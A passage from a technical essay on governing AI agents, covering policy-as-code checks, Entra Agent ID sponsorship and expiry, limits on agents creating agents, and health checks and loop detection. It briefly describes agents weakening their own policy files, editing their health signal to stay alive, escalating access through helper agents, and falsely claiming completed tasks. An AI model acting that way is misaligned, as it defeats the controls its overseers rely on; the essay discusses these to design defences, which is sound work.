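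The module also adds the agent to the registry, with its account, sponsor, expiry date and a link to the pull request, so the engineer can't forget to do it. It should write the entry first, marked as pending, and change it to active at the end. Otherwise a run that fails halfway could leave a working account that isn't in the registry.

Terraform won't act on the expiry date by itself, so the module has to pass the date to a system that can track it, such as the identity system. To renew the agent in June, the sponsor approves a pull request that changes the date. The same checks run again, so the agent has to meet the current rules even if the company approved it under last year's.

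### Warnings, overrides and hard stops

HashiCorp's policy engine for Terraform is called Sentinel. Each Sentinel rule has one of three enforcement levels, which determine what happens when a plan fails the rule. HashiCorp suggests advisory rules for teaching good habits and soft-mandatory rules for cases that need a failsafe, such as a ban on creating servers outside business hours. For agents, a company might use the levels like this:

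| Level | If a plan fails the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Terraform shows or logs a warning and the run continues | The agent's budget exceeds $100 a month |
| Soft mandatory | The run waits until somebody with the right permission overrides the failure | The agent can make payments |
| Hard mandatory | The run can't continue | The agent has no sponsor, or its expiry is more than six months away |

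The level is set outside the rule itself, in a file that lists the company's policies:

```hcl
policy "sponsor-and-expiry" {
  source            = "./sponsor-and-expiry.sentinel"
  enforcement_level = "hard-mandatory"
}

policy "payment-access" {
  source            = "./payment-access.sentinel"
  enforcement_level = "soft-mandatory"
}

policy "monthly-cost" {
  source = "./monthly-cost.sentinel"
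}
```

The last policy sets no enforcement level, so it falls back to HashiCorp's default, which is advisory. That suits a new rule, because it works like log-only mode. But if a team forgets to set the level on a spending cap, an agent with a $20,000 budget triggers only a warning.

Because the enforcement level is set separately, the same rule can also be advisory in an experimental project and hard mandatory in production. Administrators can attach a set of policies to a whole project, and according to HashiCorp's *Policy as Code*, any new workspace in the project inherits the set. An engineer therefore can't avoid the rules by creating a new workspace in that project.

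When a request fails a soft-mandatory rule, a person can decide whether to allow it. Suppose the engineer later adds `payments:write` so that the agent can pay small invoices. The payment rule fails and the run stops. In HashiCorp's example, an owner of the organisation's Terraform account can override the failure and write a comment explaining why, but somebody still has to confirm the run before Terraform applies it. The override leaves a record of who made the exception.

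If a reviewer approves an agent with the comment "approved for invoices under $50", nothing enforces the $50 limit unless it is also written into a rule at the gateway or in the payment service. If the rule that checks for payment access tests the agent's whole configuration, it will fail again at every later run, even one that only corrects a typo in the agent's purpose. Reviewers who have to override the same failure every week will soon stop reading it. A rule that tests only changes to the permissions avoids this, but it won't catch agents that already had payment access when the team wrote it.

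Anyone who can edit the file that lists the rules can delete even a hard-mandatory rule or make it advisory. An agent that writes and merges code could do this in the same pull request that creates another agent. The policies should therefore be in a separate repository that no agent can merge to, and a human should review every change there, however small.

### Owners and sponsors in Entra

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that gives agents their own accounts, is now generally available. Microsoft says its blueprints let security teams apply the same access controls to every agent made from one template and still create and remove agents individually.

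Entra divides responsibility for each agent between an owner, who runs it, and a sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft gives them different powers:

| | Owner | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Does every agent identity need one? | No | Yes |
| Who can hold the role? | A user or a program's account | A user or certain kinds of group |
| Can they change credentials and settings? | Yes | No |
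| Can they disable the agent? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they turn it back on? | Yes | No |

The last row reflects a recent change. Sponsors could re-enable an agent under earlier versions of Microsoft's documentation but can't under the current one, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to that documentation. The restriction makes sense if an owner disabled the agent because of a fault that the sponsor doesn't know about. But because owners are optional, some agents have only a sponsor. If that sponsor disables the invoice agent by mistake on a Friday evening, it stays disabled until an administrator is available.

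A program can own an agent but can't sponsor one, which keeps a human accountable. Allowing groups as sponsors weakens this accountability. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, up to five of which can be groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. If the sponsor is a group with 300 members, all 300 can disable the agent, and probably none of them feels responsible for it. A company that wants a named person as sponsor has to add that rule itself, for example as a hard-mandatory check on the `sponsor` field.

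### Access that ends unless somebody extends it

A new agent identity has only limited permissions, such as those it inherits from its blueprint. It can get more through an access package, a bundle of permissions that Entra grants together. A package can include security group memberships, permissions to call applications, and Entra roles. An administrator can assign a package directly, the sponsor can request it, or the agent can request it from its own code, in which case the request goes to the approvers the package specifies.

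An assignment can have an end date. Microsoft says Entra notifies the sponsor as the date approaches. If the company's policy allows extensions, the sponsor can ask for one, and the request can start a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access on the end date.

This default suits an abandoned agent, which loses access even if everybody has forgotten it, but it can also cut off a useful agent whose sponsor is busy. If the invoice agent has a 90-day package that starts on 1 January, its access is due to end on 1 April, just when the accounts team is closing the quarter. If the sponsor is on holiday and misses the notice, the agent fails that night. Adding a second sponsor is an easy way to reduce this risk.

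When a package expires, the agent keeps its identity and the permissions it inherited from its blueprint. If the blueprint lets every agent read the invoices, the invoice agent can still read them after its package expires. Sensitive permissions therefore belong in packages, and blueprints should grant only permissions that every agent made from them can safely keep.

### Reconfirmation and inactivity

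An access package sets an expiry date for permissions, while a lifecycle policy governs the identity itself. At a public Microsoft event in May 2026, someone asked whether companies could require people to confirm periodically that they still used an agent. Microsoft (2026) replied that companies could require such reviews but had to handle them manually, and that it planned to automate more.

Entra's lifecycle policies, now in preview, let an administrator require periodic reconfirmation that an agent is still needed, set a minimum number of sponsors, and monitor agents for inactivity. The policies can also include notifications, a grace period for fixing a problem, and an enforcement action if nobody fixes it. Requiring at least two sponsors would cover holidays and resignations, although each sponsor may assume that another is checking.

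Custom lifecycle policies need a paid licence, but one ready-made inactivity policy is free to every tenant (an organisation's own Entra environment), as Bradley (2026) explains in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*. An administrator has to turn it on. The policy notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it a year later, after 455, and nobody can change these periods.

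At the end of October 2026, the lifecycle policies were still in preview with no service guarantee, and Microsoft didn't recommend them for production. Bradley recommends turning on the free policy anyway, after checking for seasonal agents and for agents with no recorded owner or sponsor. Administrators can exclude specific agents and add a fallback address, such as a shared mailbox, for notices that would otherwise reach nobody.

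Bradley's example of an agent that needs an exclusion is one for an annual process, but quarterly agents may need one too. An agent that runs on the first day of each quarter waits 90 to 92 days between runs, so Entra's 90-day limit could disable it just before its next run. Its sponsor would have received a warning a month earlier, but only an owner or an administrator could turn it back on.

Inactivity rules also miss a common kind of waste. Suppose the accounts team moves to new software in March, but the old invoice agent keeps signing in every night and writing a report that nobody opens. It presumably never counts as inactive. Only a person can recognise that the agent has lost its purpose, and periodic reconfirmation makes somebody consider whether it is still needed. But reconfirmation depends on the sponsor answering honestly, and clicking "still needed" is easier than finding out.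 A better form would show the sponsor what the agent cost last quarter and who opened its reports.

### When the responsible person isn't in a position to judge

Some of Entra's defaults can satisfy the requirement for a sponsor without much oversight. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor. The creator has the advantage of knowing what the agent is for, but the same person then asks for the agent, vouches for it and decides every few months whether it should continue. That is acceptable for an agent that summarises its creator's own email. For an agent that can move money, the automated tests could compare the author of the pull request with the `sponsor` field and reject the request if they match.

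An agent's sponsor may change jobs or leave the company. Microsoft Entra's lifecycle workflows can run when this happens, and Microsoft provides three tasks for them. The tasks email the sponsor's manager, email any other sponsors, and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. Microsoft's overview of agent governance describes the transfer as automatic, but in its instructions an administrator adds the tasks to a workflow. A company therefore can't count on the transfer until it has checked that it has such a workflow.

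The transfer ensures that an agent has a sponsor, but the new sponsor may know nothing about it. If three of a manager's 12 employees leave in a year, and each sponsored 20 agents, the manager inherits 60 agents. If the manager then leaves, the agents pass to a director who may never have heard of any of them. When the notices arrive, extending every agent is the safest choice for the director's reputation, because ending one that turns out to matter would cause a visible failure, while keeping a useless one costs a little money each month.

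It would help if a transfer triggered an early review. The new sponsor could have 30 days to confirm each agent, with a short handover note from the person leaving, and the company could disable any agent that nobody confirms. Disabling an agent that was still needed would interrupt its work but would not delete any data.

### Open creation and agents outside the route

Until recently, only administrators and people with a special developer role could create blueprints. From 4 November 2026, any ordinary user can create blueprints and identities unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by the end of that month. Turning the setting off doesn't affect existing blueprints or stop people or applications from creating identities from them.

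A developer who creates a blueprint becomes its owner. An owner needs no further role to create identities from it, provided the application they use has the right permission. One person can therefore write the blueprint, own it, create agents from it and sponsor them all.

Open creation is still a defensible choice. A new identity can do little until somebody approves its access, so the company can concentrate its checks on that approval. Requiring permission to create any identity could also drive some people to generic application accounts, as a long block on agent identities can. For a company with good control over access packages, easy creation with strict access seems better than the reverse. A company that grants broad access to every account in the tenant should turn off open creation until it has narrowed that access.

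Other Microsoft products create identities without anyone filling in a form. When somebody makes the first agent in a project in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, Foundry creates a blueprint and an identity for the project. The project's agents share that identity until they are published, when each gets its own. A sponsor who vouches for the shared identity is therefore also vouching for any agents the project's developers add later. Copilot Studio, another Microsoft tool for building agents, gives every new agent an identity with no way to opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026). These identities at least make the agents visible. When Microsoft first previewed Agent ID in 2025, most companies didn't realise how many agents they were already running, according to Petri's *Microsoft Targets Shadow AI and Agent Sprawl*.

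None of these agents has been through the pull request described above. The platform team can find them by regularly comparing Entra's list of identities with the accounts in its Terraform files. The team disables any identity without a file unless a sponsor writes one. Foundry's shared identities need a separate rule, such as one file per project.

Entra can also block unapproved agents when they sign in. Administrators can mark approved agents with an attribute and write a Conditional Access policy that admits only those. But a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent works on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra then evaluates the user. An agent on an engineer's laptop that calls a model with a personal API key may not use Entra at all, and the company may never discover it or may find it only through network logs or an expense claim.

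### When an agent asks to create an agent

An orchestrator that needs a helper for ten minutes can't wait for someone to review a pull request, so people have to decide in advance which agents it may create. They can approve a set of templates and let agents create copies of only those. A template for a search helper might allow web searches and access to one shared folder, with a lifespan of 30 minutes. The orchestrator can fill in the task but can't change the permissions.

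Templates alone don't limit how many helpers there are or what they do next. The service that creates agents can send each request to a policy engine, with a rule like this one for Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package agents

default allow := false

allow if {
  parent := data.registry[input.caller]
  input.child.template in data.approved_templates
  parent.depth < 2
  parent.live_children < 3
  input.child.expires_at <= parent.expires_at
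  every p in input.child.permissions { p in parent.permissions }
}
```

The first line of the rule finds the caller in the registry. The other lines require an approved template, limit depth and number, stop the child from outliving its parent, and check that the parent already has every permission the child would get. The service takes the caller's name from its token and records each child's depth as one more than its parent's, because an agent could falsely report its own depth as zero.

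Here an agent that a person created has depth 0, and the maximum depth is two. Each agent above that depth can have three children at a time, so the first agent can have at most 12 descendants at once. Raising the maximum depth to four would allow 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. The limit applies to live children, so only a budget shared by the whole family limits how many an agent can create in a day. The count also has to be current, so the creation service should reserve a place before it requests a decision, as Kubernetes does with its quotas, and avoid counting that place twice.

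Permissions are the most important condition, and checking them only at creation isn't enough, because an agent identity can later request an access package from its own code. Suppose an orchestrator that can't read payroll data creates a helper. The helper passes the subset rule because it has no permissions the orchestrator lacks, but it then requests the payroll package. If an approver accepts, the orchestrator can get payroll data through the helper. The simplest fix is to bar short-lived helpers from requesting packages. A company that needs such requests should apply the subset rule to them too.

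When an administrator takes a permission away from a parent agent, any helper it created that already has the permission keeps it. Removing the permission from the parent should also remove it from all the parent's descendants, which is possible only if the registry records which agent created which.

Entra blocks agents from holding the most powerful directory roles, although administrators can assign them custom roles. This protects the tenant from the worst cases, but it doesn't compare a child agent's permissions with its parent's.

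Each helper agent still needs a responsible person. When a program creates an Entra identity without a user present, it has to specify a sponsor, and the natural choice is the parent agent's sponsor. Nobody can meaningfully review 400 helpers that each existed for ten minutes, so the sponsor should review the parent, the templates it uses and the number of helpers it created. Most helpers need only a short-lived token under the parent's identity, as long as the token carries only the helper's permissions and the logs record which helper used it.

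### How much can people review?

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, since the product launched in May 2026. Whether people can review this many depends on what they have to review. If a company has 10,000 agents and a sponsor spends ten minutes a year on each, the reviews take about 1,700 hours, or one person's working year, spread over hundreds of sponsors. But if each of those agents creates five helpers a day and someone spends ten minutes reviewing each creation, the reviews would take more than 8,000 hours a day and need about 1,000 full-time reviewers.

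The best evidence on what happens when requests exceed what reviewers can handle comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

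Before the change, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests and skipped 11. If the number of pull requests then doubled, they reviewed 136 of every 200 and skipped 64. People would have reviewed about 50% more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed grew almost sixfold.

He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for the size of the change. The AI-authored ones waited longer for review and drew more comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision and were no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that they waited because reviewers were busy, not because the code needed more rework. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them.

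The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is encouraging for automatic approval of code but weaker evidence for automatic approval of agents. Developers reverse a change when something visibly breaks, but an agent with too many permissions still works. The extra access can go unnoticed until the agent or an attacker misuses it, which could be long after the study has ended. The study also covers only one company. A request for an agent is usually much shorter than a code change, so a person may be able to check it faster.

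There is a reasonable case for reviewing every request anyway. Automatic routing works only if the people who wrote its rules foresaw which requests would be dangerous. Requesters also learn the thresholds, so if a budget over $500 triggers a review, some will ask for $499. A rule can check that a request states a purpose, but it takes a person to ask why an agent that "matches invoices" needs the staff directory. A company that creates five agents a week has few enough requests for somebody to read them all, and doing so will help it write better rules later.

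Having a person review every request stops working when requests arrive faster than reviewers can read them. If 50 arrive each day and the reviewers can read 40, 200 will be waiting after 20 working days, which is a week's work. The reviewers either let the queue grow or start approving requests without reading them. Approving unread requests is worse, because the records will still show that a person approved each agent. If rules send only one request in five to a person, the same reviewers get ten a day and have time to ask questions.

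For most companies with many agents, risk-based routing is the better choice, with human review for new templates, permissions outside a template, and anything that can spend money or send data outside the company. Templates need the most careful review because a mistake in one can affect every identity made from it, rather than a single agent.

The team also needs to check that requests approved automatically didn't need a person's review. Each month, a reviewer could pick 50 automatically approved agents at random and examine them as if they had been sent to a person. If 2% of automatic approvals are mistakes, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. One clean month is therefore only weak evidence that the error rate is below 2%, but six in a row would be very unlikely at that rate. When the reviewer finds a mistake, the team can write a rule for that case and run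 it over all the existing declarations to find the others.

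## When should a failed health check end an agent?

A sponsor may review an agent only once a quarter. Between reviews, software has to detect whether the agent has crashed, hung or started repeating the same steps, usually with a health check, a repeated test whose failure can trigger a restart or termination. Engineers developed health checks for web servers, and a mistaken restart that would be harmless to a web server can destroy hours of an agent's work.

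### What Kubernetes does when a probe fails

Kubernetes calls its health checks probes. The kubelet, a program on each machine in the cluster, carries them out by sending a request to a container or running a command inside it. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three types:

| Probe | What it tests | What happens after repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Whether the program has finished starting | The kubelet kills the container |
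| Readiness | Whether the program can take requests now | The cluster stops sending it requests but leaves it running |
| Liveness | Whether the program is stuck and needs a restart | The kubelet kills the container |

By default, the kubelet probes a container every ten seconds, waits one second for a response and starts shutting the container down after three failures in a row. It gives the container 30 seconds to shut down before forcing it to stop. The pod's restart policy then determines whether the container starts again.

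An agent usually needs more patient settings, such as these:

```yaml
startupProbe:
  httpGet: {path: /healthz, port: 8080}
  failureThreshold: 30
livenessProbe:
  httpGet: {path: /healthz, port: 8080}
  timeoutSeconds: 5
  failureThreshold: 5
readinessProbe:
  httpGet: {path: /ready, port: 8080}
```

The startup probe allows 30 failures at ten-second intervals, so the agent has five minutes to copy a large repository or load its files. The other probes don't begin until the startup probe succeeds. Without it, the liveness probe could kill a slow agent every time it set up, so the agent would never begin work.

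Readiness probes are the least disruptive of the three, but they have no effect on many agents. A failed readiness probe removes a pod from the list of addresses that receive traffic. The invoice agent starts on a schedule and fetches its own work, so nobody sends it traffic, and it keeps running as before if its readiness probe fails.

### Why a looping agent passes and a waiting agent fails

A liveness probe shows that something in the container can answer a request, often a small web server running beside the agent's main loop. In the AgentCore runaway case, an agent and a failing script sent each other messages for 58 minutes. Such a probe would probably have passed throughout, since the program stayed responsive.

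It is just as easy to write a health check that kills a working agent. Suppose the web server and the main loop share one thread, so the server can't answer probes while the agent waits for a model. If the model takes two minutes to answer a request, the third probe fails 20 to 30 seconds into the wait under the default settings, and the kubelet kills the container. If the container restarts and the agent sends the same request, the same thing happens. The agent never gets the reply, but the model provider may charge for every attempt.

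Giving the web server its own thread fixes this, but the probe then passes even if the main loop has hung. As a compromise, the main loop can record the time of each step, and the health endpoint can report a failure only when the time since the last step exceeds a limit set above the longest legitimate wait. If the slowest tool takes 15 minutes, the limit might be 20. This detects a hung agent, though late, but doesn't detect one that keeps repeating the same steps.

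### AgentCore's ping and its two failures

AgentCore Runtime uses a health check to decide whether a session is idle, and by default it ends a session that has been idle for 15 minutes. AWS's *HTTP protocol contract* requires each agent to answer requests at `/ping` with either `Healthy`, which means that it is ready for new work, or `HealthyBusy`, which means that it is working on something in the background.

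The ping matters because an agent can reply to its user before it has finished. It might say "I've started working on this" and then analyse files for 40 minutes. No new requests arrive during that time, so the platform depends on the agent to report that it is busy. According to AWS's *Handle asynchronous and long running agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, developers can mark the start and end of a background task in their code, and the software development kit then sets the status.

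AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* describes how AgentCore can end a session while the agent is still working. If a developer writes a custom ping handler that always returns `Healthy`, AgentCore counts the agent as idle and ends the session after 15 minutes, even if the agent is partway through a 40-minute analysis.

The other fault keeps idle sessions alive. A ping response can include `time_of_last_update`, which should hold the time the status last changed. Some handlers instead fill in the current time on every ping. The idle clock then restarts at each ping and never reaches 15 minutes, so the session lasts until `maxLifetime`.

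This can use up an account's session quota. Suppose a company starts 100 sessions an hour and each does five minutes of work. With a working idle timeout, each session lasts 20 minutes, so about 33 run at once. If each lasts the default maximum of eight hours, 800 run at once. AWS's fix is to change the timestamp only when the status changes or to leave it out, in which case the platform tracks the changes itself.

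Both faults were accidental, but they show how much the platform depends on a signal from the process it is supposed to govern. A developer who forgets to mark the end of a task could leave an idle agent reporting `HealthyBusy` for hours. A coding agent that can edit its own ping handler could deliberately keep its machine running. Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished their work. *CURA* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer's screen, found that 267 of 331 claims to have completed a task were correct (about 81%), and that accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

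The maximum lifetime is a useful backstop because the ping can't extend it. A platform team can also compare the ping with evidence the agent doesn't control, such as the gateway's log of tool calls or the provider's record of model use. An agent that has reported `HealthyBusy` for an hour without making a tool or model call is worth investigating, though it may only be running a long calculation.

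### Leaving a failed pod dead or replacing it

When a liveness probe fails in an Agent Sandbox environment, the container normally restarts inside the same pod unless its restart policy is `Never`. With `Never`, the pod usually counts as failed. By default, Agent Sandbox does not replace a failed pod and marks the sandbox as finished with the reason `PodFailed`. If `failedPodPolicy: Recreate` is set, it replaces the pod instead.

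Leaving the pod dead is safer for a job that shouldn't run twice, such as paying invoices, because somebody can check how far the agent got. Recreating the pod makes sense when Kubernetes evicted it because the machine ran short of memory, but the option covers only failed pods. If the agent handles the shutdown signal and exits without an error, Kubernetes can count the pod as succeeded, and Agent Sandbox won't replace it.

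The controller's back-off, the growing wait between replacements, slows the replacement of a pod that fails immediately. It has much less effect on one that fails late, because the wait resets to five seconds once a replacement has run for ten minutes. An agent that crashes after 11 minutes of work gets a new pod five seconds later, which adds up to about 130 pods a day. If each attempt uses $2 of model calls, this costs $260 a day. The back-off is meant to protect the cluster's API server from too many requests, so controlling spending requires a separate limit on the number of attempts.

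### How many healthy agents a probe kills

A probe sometimes fails on a healthy agent because the network dropped a packet or the machine was briefly overloaded. Suppose 1% of probes fail this way, independently of each other. An agent probed every ten seconds gets 8,640 probes a day, so a policy that terminates it after a single failure would do so by mistake about 86 times a day.

Requiring several failures in a row helps enormously. The chance that three particular probes all fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which gives about 0.009 false kills a day. But a company with many agents multiplies even this small number:

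| Failures in a row before a kill | False kills per agent per day | False kills per day across 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 864,000 |
| 3 (the Kubernetes default) | 0.009 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.0000009 | 0.009 |

A threshold of five seems a cheap improvement for agents, since it delays the restart of a hung agent by only 20 seconds.

The calculation is too optimistic because failures cluster. A machine that was too busy to answer one probe is probably still busy ten seconds later. Suppose a probe has a 1% chance of failing after a success but a 50% chance after a failure. Three failures in a row then occur about 21 times a day for each agent, rather than once every four months. A team should measure how often its probes fail several times in a row before it relies on a threshold.

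### When one outage fails every probe

Many agents can also fail a health check at once. Suppose a developer has the liveness check send a short test message to the model. When the model provider has an outage, the check fails for all 10,000 agents, and within about half a minute the kubelets begin killing them. None of the agents was broken, and restarting them can't repair the provider. Raising the failure threshold wouldn't help much, because a ten-minute outage is long enough for 60 failures in a row.

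The restarts can then prolong the trouble, because thousands of agents reload their files and resend their long conversations to a provider that is only just recovering. The cluster may also have to replace whole pods, and Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026) warns that recreating many of them during a large failure slows the cluster's control plane and puts pressure on its database.

Kubernetes recommends keeping checks on a program's dependencies out of the liveness probe, which should pass when the program itself is healthy. The readiness probe can also test the dependencies. Even in the readiness probe, AWS's *failure management* advises including only critical dependencies, because a check on an optional service can turn a small failure into a larger one. An agent that can work without web search shouldn't become unavailable because the search service is down.

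AWS had a failure of this kind on 20 October 2025. According to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an earlier fault had delayed the network settings of newly launched servers. The health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began testing these servers before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed although the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. The extra work overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity.

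Failed checks also led to the termination of servers behind Lambda while AWS was struggling to launch replacements. Engineers noticed the failing checks at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 they stopped the system from acting on them by turning off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back.

### Repeated actions as a sign of trouble

Since a probe can't distinguish useful work from a loop, many developers check whether the agent is making progress instead. Repetition is the easiest sign to detect, but it can be defined in several ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that treats any action repeated with the same arguments within a set number of steps as a loop. This would flag a coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests, edits again and reruns the tests, even though that is good programming practice.

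*DeLoop* (2026) avoids this by counting a step as a repeat only if the agent has made the same call before and received the same result. A second test run that shows a different error doesn't count, because the agent has learned something. This definition still wrongly flags an agent that asks every minute whether a long job has finished and is told "not yet". It also misses a real loop if each result includes the current time, which makes every result different.

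Loops are common enough that the choice of rule matters. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, and another did so in 28.9%. A rule that ended an agent at the third consecutive identical call would have ended more than a quarter of the second model's runs.

Many of those runs might have failed anyway, but some agents recover. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted repeated steps in 334 tasks across three simulated environments. Agents repeated themselves in 159 tasks and still completed 24 of them, or 15%. The share ranged from 3 of 64 tasks in one environment to 14 of 44 in another. Because of these successes, the paper treats repetition as a sign that the agent needs help, not as proof of failure. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) also found that agents succeeded less often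 when they looped more, with a correlation of −0.69. However, it tested only one mechanical puzzle, and the agents usually broke out of their loops eventually.

CURA tested a more elaborate rule, which looked for a sequence of three actions that kept recurring while few new actions appeared. Its results matched a human reviewer's on 12 of 15 long runs. But it raised false alarms on legitimately repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence. CURA concludes that a loop detector needs evidence of progress, such as a change in the files or a completed milestone.

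There is good evidence that repetition often accompanies failure, but much weaker evidence that it justifies termination. Products differ in whether they check for repetition by default. The agent stuck detector in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, is on by default and can halt a run, for example when two actions alternate for six or more cycles. OpenRouter's Doom-Loop Detection is off by default.

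A step limit can stop an agent without judging whether it is making progress, but the limit has to cover the loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 potentially endless loops in 47 of them. Many frameworks provide a step limit, but developers had left it out, disabled it or put it in the wrong place. In one project, the code kept calling the model as long as its output included a web search request, and no limit applied to that loop. The true number is probably higher, because the scan couldn't find loops that arise only from the model's behavior.

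### Spending without output

The evidence is poor for terminating coding agents early in a run because they have used many tokens and produced nothing. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs in which agents tried to fix software issues, often several per issue. After 20,000 tokens, only about a third of the runs in the main dataset had edited any code, so having no output at that point was normal.

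They then tested whether early behaviour could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones on the same issue. Their models used counts of repeated commands, error messages, edits, test runs and files opened. Given one success and one failure, the models picked the success about 50% of the time, no better than chance. By 60,000 tokens this rose to only 56% in the main dataset. The models did somewhat better when comparing runs on different issues, because the counts partly reflected how hard each issue was.

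Stopping weak-looking runs and starting again also did worse than leaving them alone. With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer issues than letting every run continue. Continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold tested. These results concern coding agents at an early stage, so they don't show that an operator should leave an agent alone after it has repeated one error for an hour.

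A model trained to recognise failure can do a little better, as Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, found with a small monitor that reads an agent's last three steps at regular intervals. They set its threshold so that it would stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set, and then tried it on two coding benchmarks with the same agent, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (subset) |
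|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have succeeded | 306 | 144 |
| Successful runs the monitor stopped | 3 (1.0%) | 40 (27.8%) |
| Runs that would have failed | 119 | 69 |
| Failing runs the monitor stopped | 6 (5.0%) | 30 (43.5%) |
| Change in cost per solved task | −4.5% | −24.2% |

On the harder benchmark, the monitor stopped more good runs than bad ones and reduced the number of solved tasks from 144 to 104. The cost per solved task still fell by almost a quarter, so judging the monitor by that figure alone would be misleading. The table also shows that a threshold that is safe for one kind of work can be quite unsafe for another.

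Liang, Ma and colleagues show that a monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of the running cost it saves, *m* is its own cost as a share of the running cost, and *r* is the share of successful runs it stops. Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of failure in the study and saved 16% of the running cost on one set of runs. But its checks cost 45% of the running cost, so the cost per solved task rose by about 35%.

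### Error rates and a proposed standard

Error rate is a more conventional measure. Liang (2026), in *Agent Health State*, proposes a standard way for agents to publish theirs at a fixed web address. The proposal is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires on 7 December 2026 unless its author renews it. It defines four states by the share of requests that get a valid response:

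- `healthy`: at least 95%
- `degraded`: from 50% up to 95%, or much slower responses than the agent's declared baseline
- `unhealthy`: below 50%
- `unknown`: too little data, such as fewer than ten requests in the measurement period

The recommended measurement period is 24 hours, which makes the signal slow. If an agent with steady traffic breaks completely, its published state stays `healthy` for 72 minutes and becomes `unhealthy` only after 12 hours. The shortest period the draft permits, five minutes, would reveal the fault much sooner, but an agent that gets one request a minute would always be `unknown` because only five requests fall within the period.

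The measure also counts any response without an error as valid, even if the answer is wrong. In the runaway case, the agent replied to every message the failing script sent, so its error rate might have looked excellent. The agent publishes these figures about itself, as with AgentCore's ping, and the draft warns that a compromised agent could report itself as healthy.

The draft's main evidence is a survey of 181,666 agents with public addresses, of which 98.8% gave no valid response. This suggests that directories list many dead agents, though the draft acknowledges that some of the addresses may be out of date. It doesn't test whether the 95% and 50% thresholds identify agents that should be stopped. The states are mainly meant to help other programs decide whether to use an agent, which requires less evidence than deciding whether to end it.

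### Responses short of termination

None of these progress measures is accurate enough to end an agent on its own. They are more useful for choosing a milder response, and the right one depends on what a false alarm would cost:

| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Risk if the alarm was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent what went wrong | A few tokens | The agent ignores the message |
| Pause it | Delay and an idle machine | The machine keeps costing money |
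| Restart it from saved work | Anything since the last save | The same fault happens again |
| Ask a person | Several minutes of somebody's time | The fault continues until they respond |
| Save its work and terminate it | The effort of resuming | Resources the agent created keep running |

Warning the agent takes few resources, so it can be tried at the first sign of repetition. The software in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses fixed rules to detect repeated failures, then sends the model a message that the same attempt has failed the same way, with an instruction to try something else. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a similar message about failed tools and found that it improved results for all four models in its main experiment, though the agents still failed in 230 of 320 episodes. After a message, they switched to a suggested alternative about half the time and retried the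 same tool in 14% of cases. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* can also switch to a stronger model for a single turn and then return to the cheaper one, with a cap on how often this happens.

Pausing is the best response when the failed check may have a cause outside the agent, such as a model outage. Setting the agent's rate limit at the gateway to zero blocks its tool calls while keeping its memory and files. On AgentCore, the idle timeout still applies, so a paused agent that reports `Healthy` loses its machine after 15 minutes.

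A restart helps when the program has hung, but much less when the agent has misunderstood its task, because the agent may misunderstand it again. Restarts also work better when the agent keeps its earlier work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which agents that restarted with their earlier edits available solved 71.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for agents that started from nothing and 66.6% without any restarts. The monitor in that test was allowed to stop up to a quarter of the runs that would have passed, which is tolerable only because the stopped agents got another attempt.

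Platforms are also reducing the overhead of restarts. Kubernetes (2026) describes a feature, designed for training models, in which a separate watcher container detects an error and restarts all the pod's containers from the last saved point. Alibaba Cloud's *Restart an Agent Sandbox container* describes a way to restart one unhealthy container and leave the others running. Both avoid recreating the pod, but the agent has to have saved its work.

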